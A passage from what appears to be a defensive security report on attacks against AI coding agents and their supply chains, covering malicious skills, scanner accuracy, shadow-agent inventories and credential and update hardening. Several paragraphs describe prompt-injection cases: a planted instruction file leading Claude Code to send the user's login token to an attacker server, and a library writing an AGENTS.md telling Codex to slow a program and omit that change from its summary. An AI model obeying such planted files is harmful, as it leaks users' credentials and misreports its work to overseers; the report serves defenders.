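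Forever Security wrote its own instruction file to test Claude Code, which was harder to fool. In about half of the attempts, Claude changed a setting so that its requests, including the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. The new server address would be visible in the settings file. But a company that routes Claude Code through a gateway such as LiteLLM changes the same kind of setting, so a defender has to compare the address with that of the company's real gateway.

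Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but David could not verify this. The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are meant to follow instruction files. This is too strong, since an agent could refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, even if the user has often worked there.

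A compromised code library can also plant instruction files. In an attack NVIDIA describes, the library detected that Codex was running and wrote a malicious AGENTS.md with instructions to slow down the developer's program and leave the change out of the agent's summary. Among other measures, NVIDIA recommends protecting the integrity of these files, so defenders should watch them in project folders as well as in Downloads.

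### Common names for attack techniques

Forever Security describes its case as text that behaves like a program, while Chandran and Kavitha call theirs an insider threat. Different wording makes it hard for security teams to recognize the same technique. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives each technique a name, a number and a definition that can be used across reports. Zenity worked with MITRE on the first set of techniques specific to agents.

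The Codex case fits MITRE's technique AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, in which an attacker changes an agent's configuration files so that the effect lasts beyond a single session and reaches every agent that shares them. The sign to look for is a change to a settings file. When MITRE investigated OpenClaw in February, it listed the technique as demonstrated and its countermeasures as still under investigation. By October, Forever Security had found an attempt to use it on a customer's machine.

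Two other MITRE entries have similar names but describe attacks that may leave evidence in different logs. AML.T0083, *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, covers an attacker who takes keys from an agent's configuration, as the ClawHub weather skill rankaj did. File-access auditing on the computer could show this. AML.T0098, *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, covers an attacker who uses the agent's tools to look for credentials in places such as mail, Slack or shared documents. This doesn't require opening a local password file, so the evidence is more likely to be in the agent's session or the connected service's log, perhaps as a series of searches for passwords.

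ATLAS does not supply these links to logs. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, includes AML.T0098 but does not yet define any artifacts (files, processes or other traces a defender could examine) for it. Each security team has to work out the mapping for its own systems.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

Scanning for malicious skills before installation avoids having to recognise them among an agent's normal activities. But researchers had few confirmed malicious skills to test the scanners on, and most of those came from a few campaigns. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the wild and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. They added 27 from the scanners' own test files and generated another 3,214.

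The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and hiding place. To create each skill, a language model used a real harmless skill as a template and added malicious code, malicious instructions or both. A coding agent then used the skill in an isolated container while the researchers recorded its file, process and network activity. They kept a skill if these records contained the expected behaviour or if a second language model classified the attack as present with enough confidence. They kept 3,214 of the 3,757 candidates. Two reviewers checked a sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

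For comparison, Guo and colleagues used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they assumed to be harmless. The table gives their results for five scanners, with false alarm rates calculated from their counts.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
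| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The first three scanners use a language model to judge what a skill is for. They catch more attacks, but they also flag harmless skills that need to install programs or request tokens. Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal look for more specific evidence and miss most of the attacks. VirusTotal's measured false alarm rate is probably lower than its true rate, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

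VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the wild skills. Most of these skills delivered conventional malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but it caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. A registry that relied on VirusTotal would stop most copies of ClawHavoc but could still let through a skill like rankaj.

Most of the scanners did worse on malicious instructions than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of the attacks in code and 74.8% of those that used only instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. The weakness of Sentry's scanner is that it also flagged 937 harmless skills.

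In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms with a small language model that a company can run on its own computers, so private code need not leave them. Conventional analysis tools first search the whole package for sensitive actions, such as reading credentials or contacting a server. The model separately reads SKILL.md and works out what the skill should need to do. It then uses the findings and the surrounding code to judge whether the skill's purpose justifies those actions. For example, network access makes sense in a skill that deploys software but needs an explanation in one that formats documents.

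On MalSkillBench, SKILLLITE caught 86.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones, taking about 27 seconds per skill. Without the step that works out a skill's purpose, detection on another test collection fell from 96.1% to 29.2%.

SKILLLITE did less well on real attacks. Ou and colleagues tested it on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed in the wild and on 299 harmless ones. It caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard, running on the same small model, caught 87.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 16.7% of the harmless ones. SKILLLITE mostly missed skills whose sensitive actions seemed to fit their stated purpose.

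### Why most alarms are false

About a third of the skills in that last test were malicious, far more than in most public collections. Liu and colleagues found those 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a hypothetical scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

The scanner would catch about 149 of the 157 malicious skills. It would also flag 5% of the other 98,223, or about 4,911. Only 3% of the roughly 5,060 flagged skills would be malicious. SKILLLITE's measured rates on real attacks would give a similar result, with about 116 malicious skills among 4,830 flagged.

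The scan would still be useful because it would reduce the number of skills to review by about 95% and miss only eight malicious ones. But reviewing the flagged skills at ten minutes each would take more than 840 hours, and a registry that deleted all of them would remove 33 harmless skills for each malicious one.

The same imaginary scanner would have been much more informative on ClawHub in early February, when Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. It would have flagged about 450 skills, and 324 of them (72%) would have been malicious. The scanner's accuracy is the same in both examples, so an alarm means little without an estimate of how common malicious skills are in the collection.

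A second scanner can remove some false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Guo and colleagues required Sentry's scanner or AI-Infra-Guard to agree with two tools built for other purposes, one to detect malicious packages and one to detect injected instructions. False alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the combination caught only about 36% of the malicious skills.

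Alerts on developers' computers have the same problem. If 200 developers each change their agent's settings once a week, an alert on every change will go off more than 10,000 times a year, perhaps without a single attack. An alert limited to new MCP servers whose commands install software would go off much less often and still have caught the entry in the Codex case. Chandran and Kavitha advise running new rules in report-only mode at first, so the security team can learn what its developers' agents normally do before it blocks anything.

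## Finding the agents that IT did not install

CyberProof and Forever Security detected the attacks they reported on computers that already ran monitoring software. An agent on an employee's home computer or a rented server would not have set off an alert. The IT department also can't revoke an agent's tokens after a theft if it doesn't know the agent exists.

### How they get there

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says employees commonly install an agent on a work laptop and let it use the accounts already signed in there. The post explains that these agents are hard to track because they act under the employee's account, sometimes with a password the employee has handed over, and so have no identity of their own that the company could enter in a central list.

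An employee who wants an agent to work overnight may rent a server for it, as most owners of public OpenClaw panels seem to have done. The company has no administrator access to that server and may not know its address. Other agents need no installation. For example, an employee may give a mail-sorting web service OAuth access to a work account, and the agent runs on the service's computers.

Another program's update can also install an agent, as the altered Cline release did with OpenClaw. The employee in that case chose to install Cline but not OpenClaw.

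Coding agents have added a newer route by installing packages that nobody at the company chose. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test by researchers at an Israeli start-up. Many companies publish documentation for AI models in a file called llms.txt. The researchers scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, big technology companies and Fortune 500 firms. On 120 of them, or about 2%, the file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered.

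The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

Those files were genuine documentation, and no attacker had written their instructions, but they named packages that nobody had registered. The employee may never have seen the name, so asking staff what they have installed will not uncover these packages. The researchers' packages only reported back, but a criminal who registered the same names could have delivered an agent or a credential stealer.

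### What each kind of search shows

A company can look for agents in several places, most of which it already has records for. DNS logs, for example, list the domain names a computer has looked up.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software and process lists from managed computers | Installed programs, running gateways and the user account behind each | Personal computers and rented servers; some containers and editor extensions; a process that stopped before the check |
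| Package searches | The exact version of a package and its folder | Programs that came another way; a version that a later update has replaced |
| Agent and MCP configuration files | Connected tools, server addresses and sometimes plain-text credentials | Files in unusual folders; agents whose settings are on a vendor's servers |
| Network and DNS records | Machines that contact model providers, registries or MCP servers | Traffic from home or a phone connection; often, whether an agent or a person was using the model |
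| Lists of OAuth grants | Outside services connected to work accounts, wherever they run | Agents that use a password, an API key or the employee's browser session |
| Cloud and service accounts | Agents with an account of their own | Agents that borrow an employee's account |
| Scans of the organisation's own internet addresses | Control panels that outsiders can reach | Gateways that listen only on loopback; servers that staff rented privately |

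The list of OAuth grants is usually the best place to start looking for an agent on a machine the company has never seen. The mail or code service keeps that list itself, and an administrator can often revoke a grant from the page that shows it.

An agent that uses an employee's login is harder to find. Roval AI's *Shadow agents* points out that the company's identity system shows a user with normal access, even if an agent is using that access 200 times an hour. The volume may reveal the agent, since few employees open files at that rate all night, but a scheduled backup can look similar.

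Network records are more useful if the company sends its model traffic through a gateway such as LiteLLM. Any laptop that contacts a model provider directly has then bypassed the gateway, and someone can investigate why.

A company that searches only its laptops could miss many unknown agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed IT and security staff about where such agents turn up. The most common answers were internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Another 40% named online business software with built-in automation, and the same share named workflows that developers had created.

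### A search for Cline 2.3.0

Suppose a company with 200 developers learns on 18 February 2026 that somebody published the altered Cline release the day before. The company has to search for both Cline and OpenClaw, because OpenClaw stays on a machine after Cline is removed.

The company should search for installs made after Cline published a clean version, as well as those made in the eight hours before. The altered release stayed on npm, so a project whose lock file (a list of exact package versions) specified 2.3.0 could still install it.

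Likhith tells affected users to update Cline first, which is good advice for one developer. A company should search for the affected version before sending everybody that advice, because updating overwrites the version number it needs to find. The search should cover both npm's global folder and individual project folders. Developers who keep several versions of Node.js, the software that runs npm packages, may have several global folders.

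If three laptops have version 2.3.0 and nine have a newer one, the nine can't be ruled out, because any of them could have had 2.3.0 for a few hours before updating. To check them, the company needs evidence from before the update, such as a log of the programs npm started, npm's own recent log files, or the download records of an internal package mirror.

The second search, for OpenClaw, should cover all 200 laptops. Suppose it finds 14 copies: on the three laptops with Cline 2.3.0, on five of the nine with a newer Cline, and on six without Cline. The employees who use those last six probably installed OpenClaw themselves, though one of them may have since removed Cline.

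The installation date helps with the other eight, but it can mislead because the script would have updated any existing copy and given its files a new date. The age of OpenClaw's settings folder in the user's home directory is better evidence. If the folder is older than 17 February, the employee was probably already using OpenClaw. The search should also cover OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

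The company then needs to know whether each copy has run. Likhith lists the settings folder, a background service and a gateway on local port 18789 as the traces to look for. The port check has to run on the laptop itself, because the gateway normally listens only on loopback. The company can simply remove a copy that has not run, but if it has run, the company should also replace the credentials on that machine.

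Likhith warns that the release could have put OpenClaw on build machines that held cloud credentials and GitHub tokens. Hosting companies often delete a build machine after each job, so there may be nothing left to search, but the job's log should still show which version of Cline the job installed. The company's permanent build servers need the same two searches as the laptops. Somebody should also search repositories and open pull requests for version 2.3.0, or the next build may reinstall it.

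After removing the unwanted copies, the company should run both searches again. Neither search covers employees' own computers, so the company has to ask employees to check those. The company also now knows about six agents unrelated to the attack.

### What to record about each agent

An inventory is useful if it helps people answer the questions that come up during an incident. The examples in the table come from the 2026 cases.

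| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who can tell us whether this was intentional? | Nobody had chosen the OpenClaw copies that came with Cline |
| Purpose | Is this normal for this agent? | A coding agent had no reason to read saved browser passwords |
| Host | Which machine do we isolate and search? | Many OpenClaw gateways ran on rented servers |
| Credentials and scopes | What do we revoke, and what could a thief have reached? | LiteLLM's Agent Platform held an organisation owner's GitHub token |
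| Plugins and versions | Do we have the add-on in this warning? | ClawHavoc involved hundreds of differently named skills |
| Update source | Could the bad release have reached us without anyone acting? | Some LiteLLM servers followed the "main-stable" image |
| Date of last review | How far can we trust the other fields? | An agent's owner may have left since |

The credentials field should list each secret's name and where to revoke it. It should not contain the secret itself, or the inventory becomes another place to steal keys from. Such an entry would have given LiteLLM staff a list of keys to revoke after the leak in May, and somebody might have questioned the owner's token.

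Plugin versions go out of date fastest, so software should collect them. It should check the files on disk, because the agents affected by Plugin4Shell could report the approved commit while running other code.

ABT Labs proposes a longer entry that adds a risk tier, the systems and MCP servers the agent may use, and a status of active, suspended or decommissioned. The status field is worth the extra work because an agent nobody uses any more can keep its permissions and credentials for years, and only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

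### What the surveys measured

In the alliance's online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, 82% said their organisation had discovered a previously unknown AI agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. The press release headline presents this as a finding that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments".

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the wording "AI agent or workflow", which is broader than agents alone. The figure measures how many organisations looked and found something, not how many still have unknown agents, and an organisation that never looked would count among the 18%. The alliance thinks these discoveries contradict the confidence that 68% of respondents had in their visibility, but some of them may have been confident because their searches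 had worked.

Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. A second survey by the alliance, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), found that most organisations use several agent platforms across different departments. Zenity, which also sells agent security, sponsored that survey.

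Other figures are no more reliable. Brightmoor (2026), in *The Visibility Paradox*, cites alliance data in which 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range that covers both a single forgotten experiment and a serious loss of control. Bowling (2026), in *Shadow AI Agents*, reports a survey by the vendor Nokod in which 200 security chiefs could track 44% of the AI apps, agents and automations their colleagues had built. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing the total, so the 44% must be a guess. *Shadow AI Evolves into Leading Cyber Threat* reports that the security company ThreatDown found that 74% of organisations had more AI tools running than they expected, but ThreatDown counted AI tools of all kinds, not just agents.

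Shadow AI Watch quotes an August 2025 report by the security company Netskope, in which 5.5% of organisations had users running agents built with programming frameworks. That is about a fifteenth of the alliance's figure, but Netskope used a narrower definition and OpenClaw did not yet exist.

Together, the surveys make it likely that unmanaged agents are common, but they don't give a rate that a company could plan with. A company would learn more by reviewing its own OAuth grants and package lists for a week.

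### Official guidance and platform registries

The most detailed government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and they recommend a trusted registry that ties those identities to approved roles. They say operators should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed in it.

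The agencies also recommend a registry of third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions. They warn that agents may load new packages while they work, as Schneier describes, so a list of components made at installation can be out of date the same day.

Denying access to unlisted keys works for an agent that has its own key. But the mail service will accept an OpenClaw copy that uses an employee's mail token, because the company issued that token to a real person. The agencies address this part of their advice mainly to agent developers, and a company can't redesign every program its staff download. NIST likewise wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, but expects agents on local machines to "persist". A registry is therefore most reliable for agents the company builds or buys, and the company will still have to search for the rest.

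NIST has published less on the subject than the May guidance contains. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, consists mostly of questions. One is whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The answer affects any inventory, because a weekly check is likely to miss an agent that exists for ten minutes. Registering the program that creates such agents may be more practical.

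The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November. That description still calls the demonstration project "planned". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts in late October. NIST also intends to publish security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft of either on 20 October. (US agencies must now call AI "super intelligence".) NIST (2026) finalised a related document, its guidelines on protecting access tokens, on 15 September.

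The US government has the same difficulty with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which automatically adds agents that staff build in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry to their company's directory. NIST reports that many vendors are building such registries. Staff don't have to register these agents by hand, but the automatic entries cover only agents made on the vendor's platform. A copy of OpenClaw on a laptop gets an entry only if a person or another discovery tool adds it.

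### Ban or register

The company that found six unexpected copies of OpenClaw could ban the program. A ban is easy to explain, and it makes search results easy to interpret because every copy found breaks the rule. A temporary ban would have been sensible in January 2026, before OpenClaw required a login by default.

There is only indirect evidence for the usual objection to bans, that they push agents onto personal machines. Roval AI cites a Gartner survey of 302 security leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees used prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that many people ignore bans, but the figure combines suspicion with evidence, covers generative AI in general, and cannot show how many people would have used the tools without a ban. Brightmoor cites a finding by the security company Proofpoint that more than 60% of users rely on personal, unmanaged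 AI tools, but this does not show why they use them.

Still, the objection is plausible, and the consequences of being wrong about it are serious. Once an agent moves to a private laptop, the company can no longer find it through software lists, package searches or configuration files, and loses most of its network records. It keeps the OAuth grants and the logs of the services the agent uses. It may also lose its employees' cooperation. On 18 February it would have to ask staff whether they had Cline at home, and anyone who had broken a rule to install it would have a reason not to answer. NIST, writing about consumers' agents, argues that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" or people will go on sharing their passwords with agents, and the same is probably true of employees.

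Attackers will not register their agents, and agents that came with an update will go unregistered because nobody knows they are there. But if employees have registered their legitimate agents, the next search for OpenClaw will leave IT with a short list of unexplained copies instead of a long list of employees to interview. This only works if registration is quick, because staff will go around a month-long approval process as they would a ban.

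Registration should also determine whether an agent gets credentials. ABT Labs' rule is that an agent without an entry gets none, and the agencies' advice on unlisted keys supports the same approach. An employee who registers a mail agent could receive a token limited to reading mail, while the mail service refuses OAuth grants to services the company has not approved. That refusal also applies to agents on private laptops, which a ban on installing software does not cover.

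For most organisations this is the better policy, with bans only where an agent could do the most harm, such as on machines that hold customer records. The agencies are stricter and would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that follows their advice has to decide which tasks those are, and it can't do that for agents it doesn't know it has.

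## Hardening interfaces, credentials and updates

Once a company has a list of its agents, it can decide who may connect to them, which credentials they hold and how they receive new code. Most controls add some inconvenience or take staff time, and no single control would have stopped all six of the 2026 cases.

### Management interfaces

Other computers cannot connect to a gateway that listens only on loopback, so this setting would have kept strangers away from the open OpenClaw panels. An owner who uses the agent only on the machine where it runs loses nothing by it. Attackers could still use web pages in the owner's own browser to steal OpenClaw's access token or guess its password, so a loopback gateway also needs a login and prompt updates.

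Many owners exposed their panels to use them remotely. A virtual private network (VPN) allows remote access without a public port. The owner installs VPN software on the gateway's machine and on each approved phone or laptop, and a firewall drops all other outside traffic before it reaches the gateway. Someone has to enrol each device, remove lost ones and keep the VPN software updated. If an outside service must send events to the agent, the owner can expose only the address that receives them and keep the panel private.

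Restricting access to a private network matters most for a shared LiteLLM gateway, which can't listen only on loopback because other machines have to use it. This restriction would have stopped outsiders from exploiting the login flaws of 2026, but not employees or anyone who had taken over an employee's laptop.

If a panel must stay public, the reverse proxy in front of it should require a separate login before forwarding any request. Visitors who fail that login can't exploit a flaw in the gateway's own login check. Programs can't fill in a login page, so a proxy in front of LiteLLM would have to check a certificate or a second key instead, and every agent would need one.

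The gateway also needs a real login. Shriki found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways accepted a default master key or required no login. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* (2026) advises OpenClaw owners to set a gateway password and check that the proxy passes the correct headers. An owner can test the login by opening the panel's address on a phone that has never logged in, with Wi-Fi and the VPN off. A test from the gateway's own machine proves little, because gateways often apply looser checks to local connections.

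### Credentials

An agent with its own account has separate entries in a service's logs, and an administrator can shut it off without locking out an employee. The company has to create that account, possibly pay for it, and close it when it retires the agent. LiteLLM's virtual keys provide separate identities for model access with little work or expense, but the company has to set up identities for the mail service and GitHub separately.

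Narrowly scoped credentials limit what a thief can do before anyone notices. LiteLLM's Agent Platform only had to open pull requests, and a service account restricted to that job could not have switched off the rules that protected releases. However, tasks sometimes fail for lack of a permission, which tempts people to grant far too many. Some services also make narrow scopes awkward. On npm, for example, Cline could have limited a token to nightly builds only by publishing them as a separate package.

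An expiry date disables a credential even if everyone has forgotten about it. The intruder used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after it leaked, so a 90-day limit would have made it useless by 25 August, more than six weeks before the break-in. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes a worse example at the hosting platform Zeabur. In October an attacker used the company's leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's admin tokens never expired, and nobody had changed them since January 2024.

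A 90-day limit doesn't stop an attacker who uses stolen credentials within hours. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker behind LiteLLM 1.107.0 was trying out stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of uploading that version. A one-hour token would have expired by then, but the malware's back door repeated the theft every hour and could have collected the replacement. Short lifetimes also help little if the attacker has the refresh token. An agent that works overnight needs a way to renew its access, and the credential it uses to do so needs the strongest protection.

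Credential revocation needs to be tested. Cline, LiteLLM and Zeabur each tried to deal with exposed credentials but left at least one working. Zeabur's staff missed the admin tokens when they replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August. The reliable check is to send a harmless request with the old credential and confirm that the service refuses it.

Staff at Cline can now confirm that a key was revoked by running such a test or by comparing fingerprints, which are short values computed from a secret that let people check whether two keys match without displaying them. Testing takes a few minutes per key, but staff must store the old secret safely until the test is done.

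Companies also have to revoke the copies of their keys that suppliers hold. Heaton counts six suppliers, including LiteLLM, that told customers about leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October. One of them, the hosting company Railway, told every customer to replace all their environment variables. A customer that used the same provider key on Railway, in its gateway and on its laptops had to change it in all three places, but with a separate key for each, it would have had to replace only Railway's.

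### The agent's host

If file permissions are set correctly, running the agent under a separate account on the developer's computer prevents it from reading the developer's SSH keys and browser passwords. The account is quick to set up, but the developer has to share project folders with it, and programs in both accounts can still connect to the same local ports.

A container gives the agent its own file system and network address, so the agent sees only the folders the owner shares. An owner can undo this by sharing the whole home folder, or by letting the agent control Docker, because the agent could then start another container with access to the entire machine. Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there could let hostile code escape.

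A separate machine avoids that risk but is one more system to pay for and patch. Renting one can also create a new exposure if the owner puts the agent's panel on the internet. Nearly all the public OpenClaw gateways that Hunt.io sampled were on hosting companies' servers.

No form of isolation protects a token that the agent holds, because the agent must be able to use it and so anyone who controls the agent can use it too. A well-isolated mail agent, for example, can still forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. O'Reilly's administrator rights on one exposed OpenClaw machine were confined to a container, but an agent's own keys are usually in the same container.

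Restricting outgoing connections can limit the theft. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked the stealer in LiteLLM 1.107.0 from sending stolen data to the look-alike "litellm.dev" address. But if the list includes GitHub, an attacker can still receive data through a GitHub account. On a cloud server, the owner should also block the agent's access to the metadata service, where the stealer requested the server's own credentials. The owner must keep all these settings where the agent can't change them. OpenClaw's sandbox didn't meet this requirement in January, because the token an attacker could steal also controlled the sandbox.

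### Plugins and packages

A company can let its agents install plugins only from sources it has approved. This would have kept out the ClawHavoc skills if the company had read each skill before approving it, rather than just trusting ClawHub. Serving the reviewed copies from the company's own repository also prevents an author from replacing a plugin after it has been approved. However, staff then have to wait for someone to review each update before they can use it.

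An approved source can still supply a flawed plugin. Red Hat describes Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace that read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model as trusted instructions. Anyone who planted such a file in a repository could steer the agent of a developer who opened that repository. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, all five planted files led the model to leak environment variables and local secrets. Anthropic replied that the plugin worked as designed, because the user had already chosen to trust the folder.

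Red Hat recommends reading skill files as carefully as code. Reviewers should look for access that the skill's purpose does not explain, encoded data, and instructions to hide a step from the user. Scanners that use language models catch most malicious instructions, though they also flag many harmless skills, so Red Hat goes too far in saying that skill files have no automated defence.

A pin keeps the reviewed version in place only if the software checks the download against it. Claude Code and Codex now compare the installed commit with the pin. Python's installer, pip, can compare each package file with a recorded hash. A container image can be pinned by its digest, a hash of the image's contents. A tag doesn't guarantee the contents because it can be changed to point to another version. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the March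 attackers rewrote the tags of Trivy's GitHub component to point to their malicious release.

Pins have to cover dependencies as well. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its dependencies were pinned, according to Dholakia and Jaffer. The drawback of pinning is that somebody has to update the pin for every security fix. Tools such as Dependabot propose these updates automatically, but a person still has to review them.

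Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Cline release from installing OpenClaw, but packages that compile a component during installation then fail until someone allows their scripts individually. The setting belongs in the package manager, where it also applies to installations that an agent starts. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an estimate by Bloom Security that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer.

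A package can run code without an install script. The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 ran whenever Python started. In May, a malicious version of Mistral's Python library ran its code when a program imported the library. That attack did not affect LiteLLM because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the library.

### Publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing would have removed the token that the outsider used to publish Cline 2.3.0. It requires nothing from users and only some setup from maintainers, but an old token will still work unless maintainers also turn off token-based publishing.

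The registry must also identify the right repository. Adebayo reports that npm had identified trusted repositories by name rather than by permanent ID. Anyone who obtained a name that a project had abandoned might have been able to publish to that project's users. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, and GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report.

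In a provenance check, the user's software reads a release's attestation and refuses the release if it did not come from the expected workflow. Cline 2.3.0 had no attestation, although earlier builds did, so a rule rejecting releases that suddenly lack one would have blocked it. Such a rule will occasionally block a legitimate urgent fix that a maintainer uploads by hand.

The October LiteLLM release would have passed an attestation check because LiteLLM's own workflow built it, even though the source code was the intruder's. Attestations help against a stolen publishing token but not against someone who controls the publisher's pipeline.

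Comparing the package with the public source, as Singh did afterwards, could have caught the October release. Users would struggle to do this for every package, but a registry or security company could do it once for everyone. The comparison would still miss malicious code that an intruder had merged into the public repository.

### The conflict over waiting periods

Some package managers can refuse any release younger than a chosen age. This works if someone else finds a malicious release before the wait ends. The March LiteLLM releases were available for about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff. Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for under two hours. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) warned the public of the October release about two hours after its upload. Cline's altered release was the newest version for eight hours. A two-day delay is longer than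 any of these periods.

The delay would still work if everyone adopted it, at least for releases that scanners can recognise. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release by comparing it with earlier ones, without relying on reports from victims. A delay is much less effective when detection is slow, as with the malicious Paperclip skills, which stayed on a public registry for three weeks.

The delay rule should also skip deprecated versions and any that an advisory lists as malicious. Cline deprecated version 2.3.0 but did not delete it, so under a two-day delay the bad version would have become old enough to install on 19 February, almost eight hours before its replacement. A package manager that ignored the deprecation could have installed it during those hours.

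Delaying a security fix can be dangerous. The first recorded attack on LiteLLM's database flaw came 36 hours after the flaw was listed in GitHub's global advisory database. An owner who installed the fix two days after the listing would have been exposed for the last 12 hours.

A two-day wait before updating was dangerous if it began when the warning arrived rather than when LiteLLM released the fix. Dholakia and Jaffer say that the fix came out before LiteLLM published its advisory on 20 April. Software set to update automatically two days after a release would therefore have had the fix by 22 April, more than three days before the first recorded attack.

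That margin may be shrinking. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) now assume in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attacks will follow the release of a patch rather than its advisory, because AI can find the flaw from the patch. They give no measurements, but if they are right, taking even two days to install a release is too long for a gateway on the public internet.

A separate fast path for urgent fixes eases the conflict. Ordinary updates wait two days, but a fix can skip the wait if it closes a serious flaw that attackers can reach on the company's own systems. Before installing it, someone confirms the flaw with a source outside the project, compares the new release with the previous one and tries it on one server. A backport, which adds the fix to an older version without the newest features, makes the comparison easier and reduces the considerable risk of new bugs. LiteLLM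 reports that one customer's LiteLLM servers crashed dozens of times in September after a faulty stable release. The repair came four days after the release, so a two-day delay would not have helped.

Attackers can abuse the fast path by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. ClawHavoc's publisher disguised 28 malicious skills as automatic updaters. An advisory from the project is not enough to show that a fix is genuine, because the October intruder had owner access to LiteLLM's repositories and could probably have published an advisory there. Confirmation from outside the project is safer but slower. GitHub's global database listed the LiteLLM flaw four days after the project did.

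LiteLLM tried another kind of fast path from 6 to 27 October, distributing a fix to customers with an enterprise licence through a private registry before publishing it. The flaw had let outsiders become administrators on those customers' gateways. Jensen and colleagues call the trial a success, but every release had to go out twice, which took up most of the release engineers' time for three weeks. The embargo also lasted a week longer than planned because the company had trouble making sure customers knew about the fix and had installed it.

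A private fix is harder to verify because outsiders have no public source to compare it with. The check that exposed version 1.107.0 would therefore not work, and a criminal could send customers a fake notice about a secret update. Secrecy can also fail. From 10 October, for most of the embargo, an intruder had owner access to all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. If the fix was in one of them, the intruder could have read it.

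The trial also overlapped with the push for faster releases that led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule, as Jensen and Wang describe. A fast release process needs to keep the same approvals as the normal one and save time elsewhere, for example by having a second approver on call.

Private network access reduces the need to choose between installing updates quickly and checking them first. If outsiders can't reach a gateway, its owner can usually wait two days before installing a fix for a flaw they would exploit. If a gateway is public, its owner can take it off the internet while somebody checks the update. For most companies, the best rule is a two-day delay with a narrow exception for confirmed flaws, but it works well only if few of their gateways are public.

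### The controls against the six cases

Users are responsible for some of the controls in the table, and publishers for others. A control counts as stopping a case if it would have broken the attack chain at any point. The marks for Plugin4Shell refer to the researchers' demonstration, since nobody is known to have used it in a real attack.

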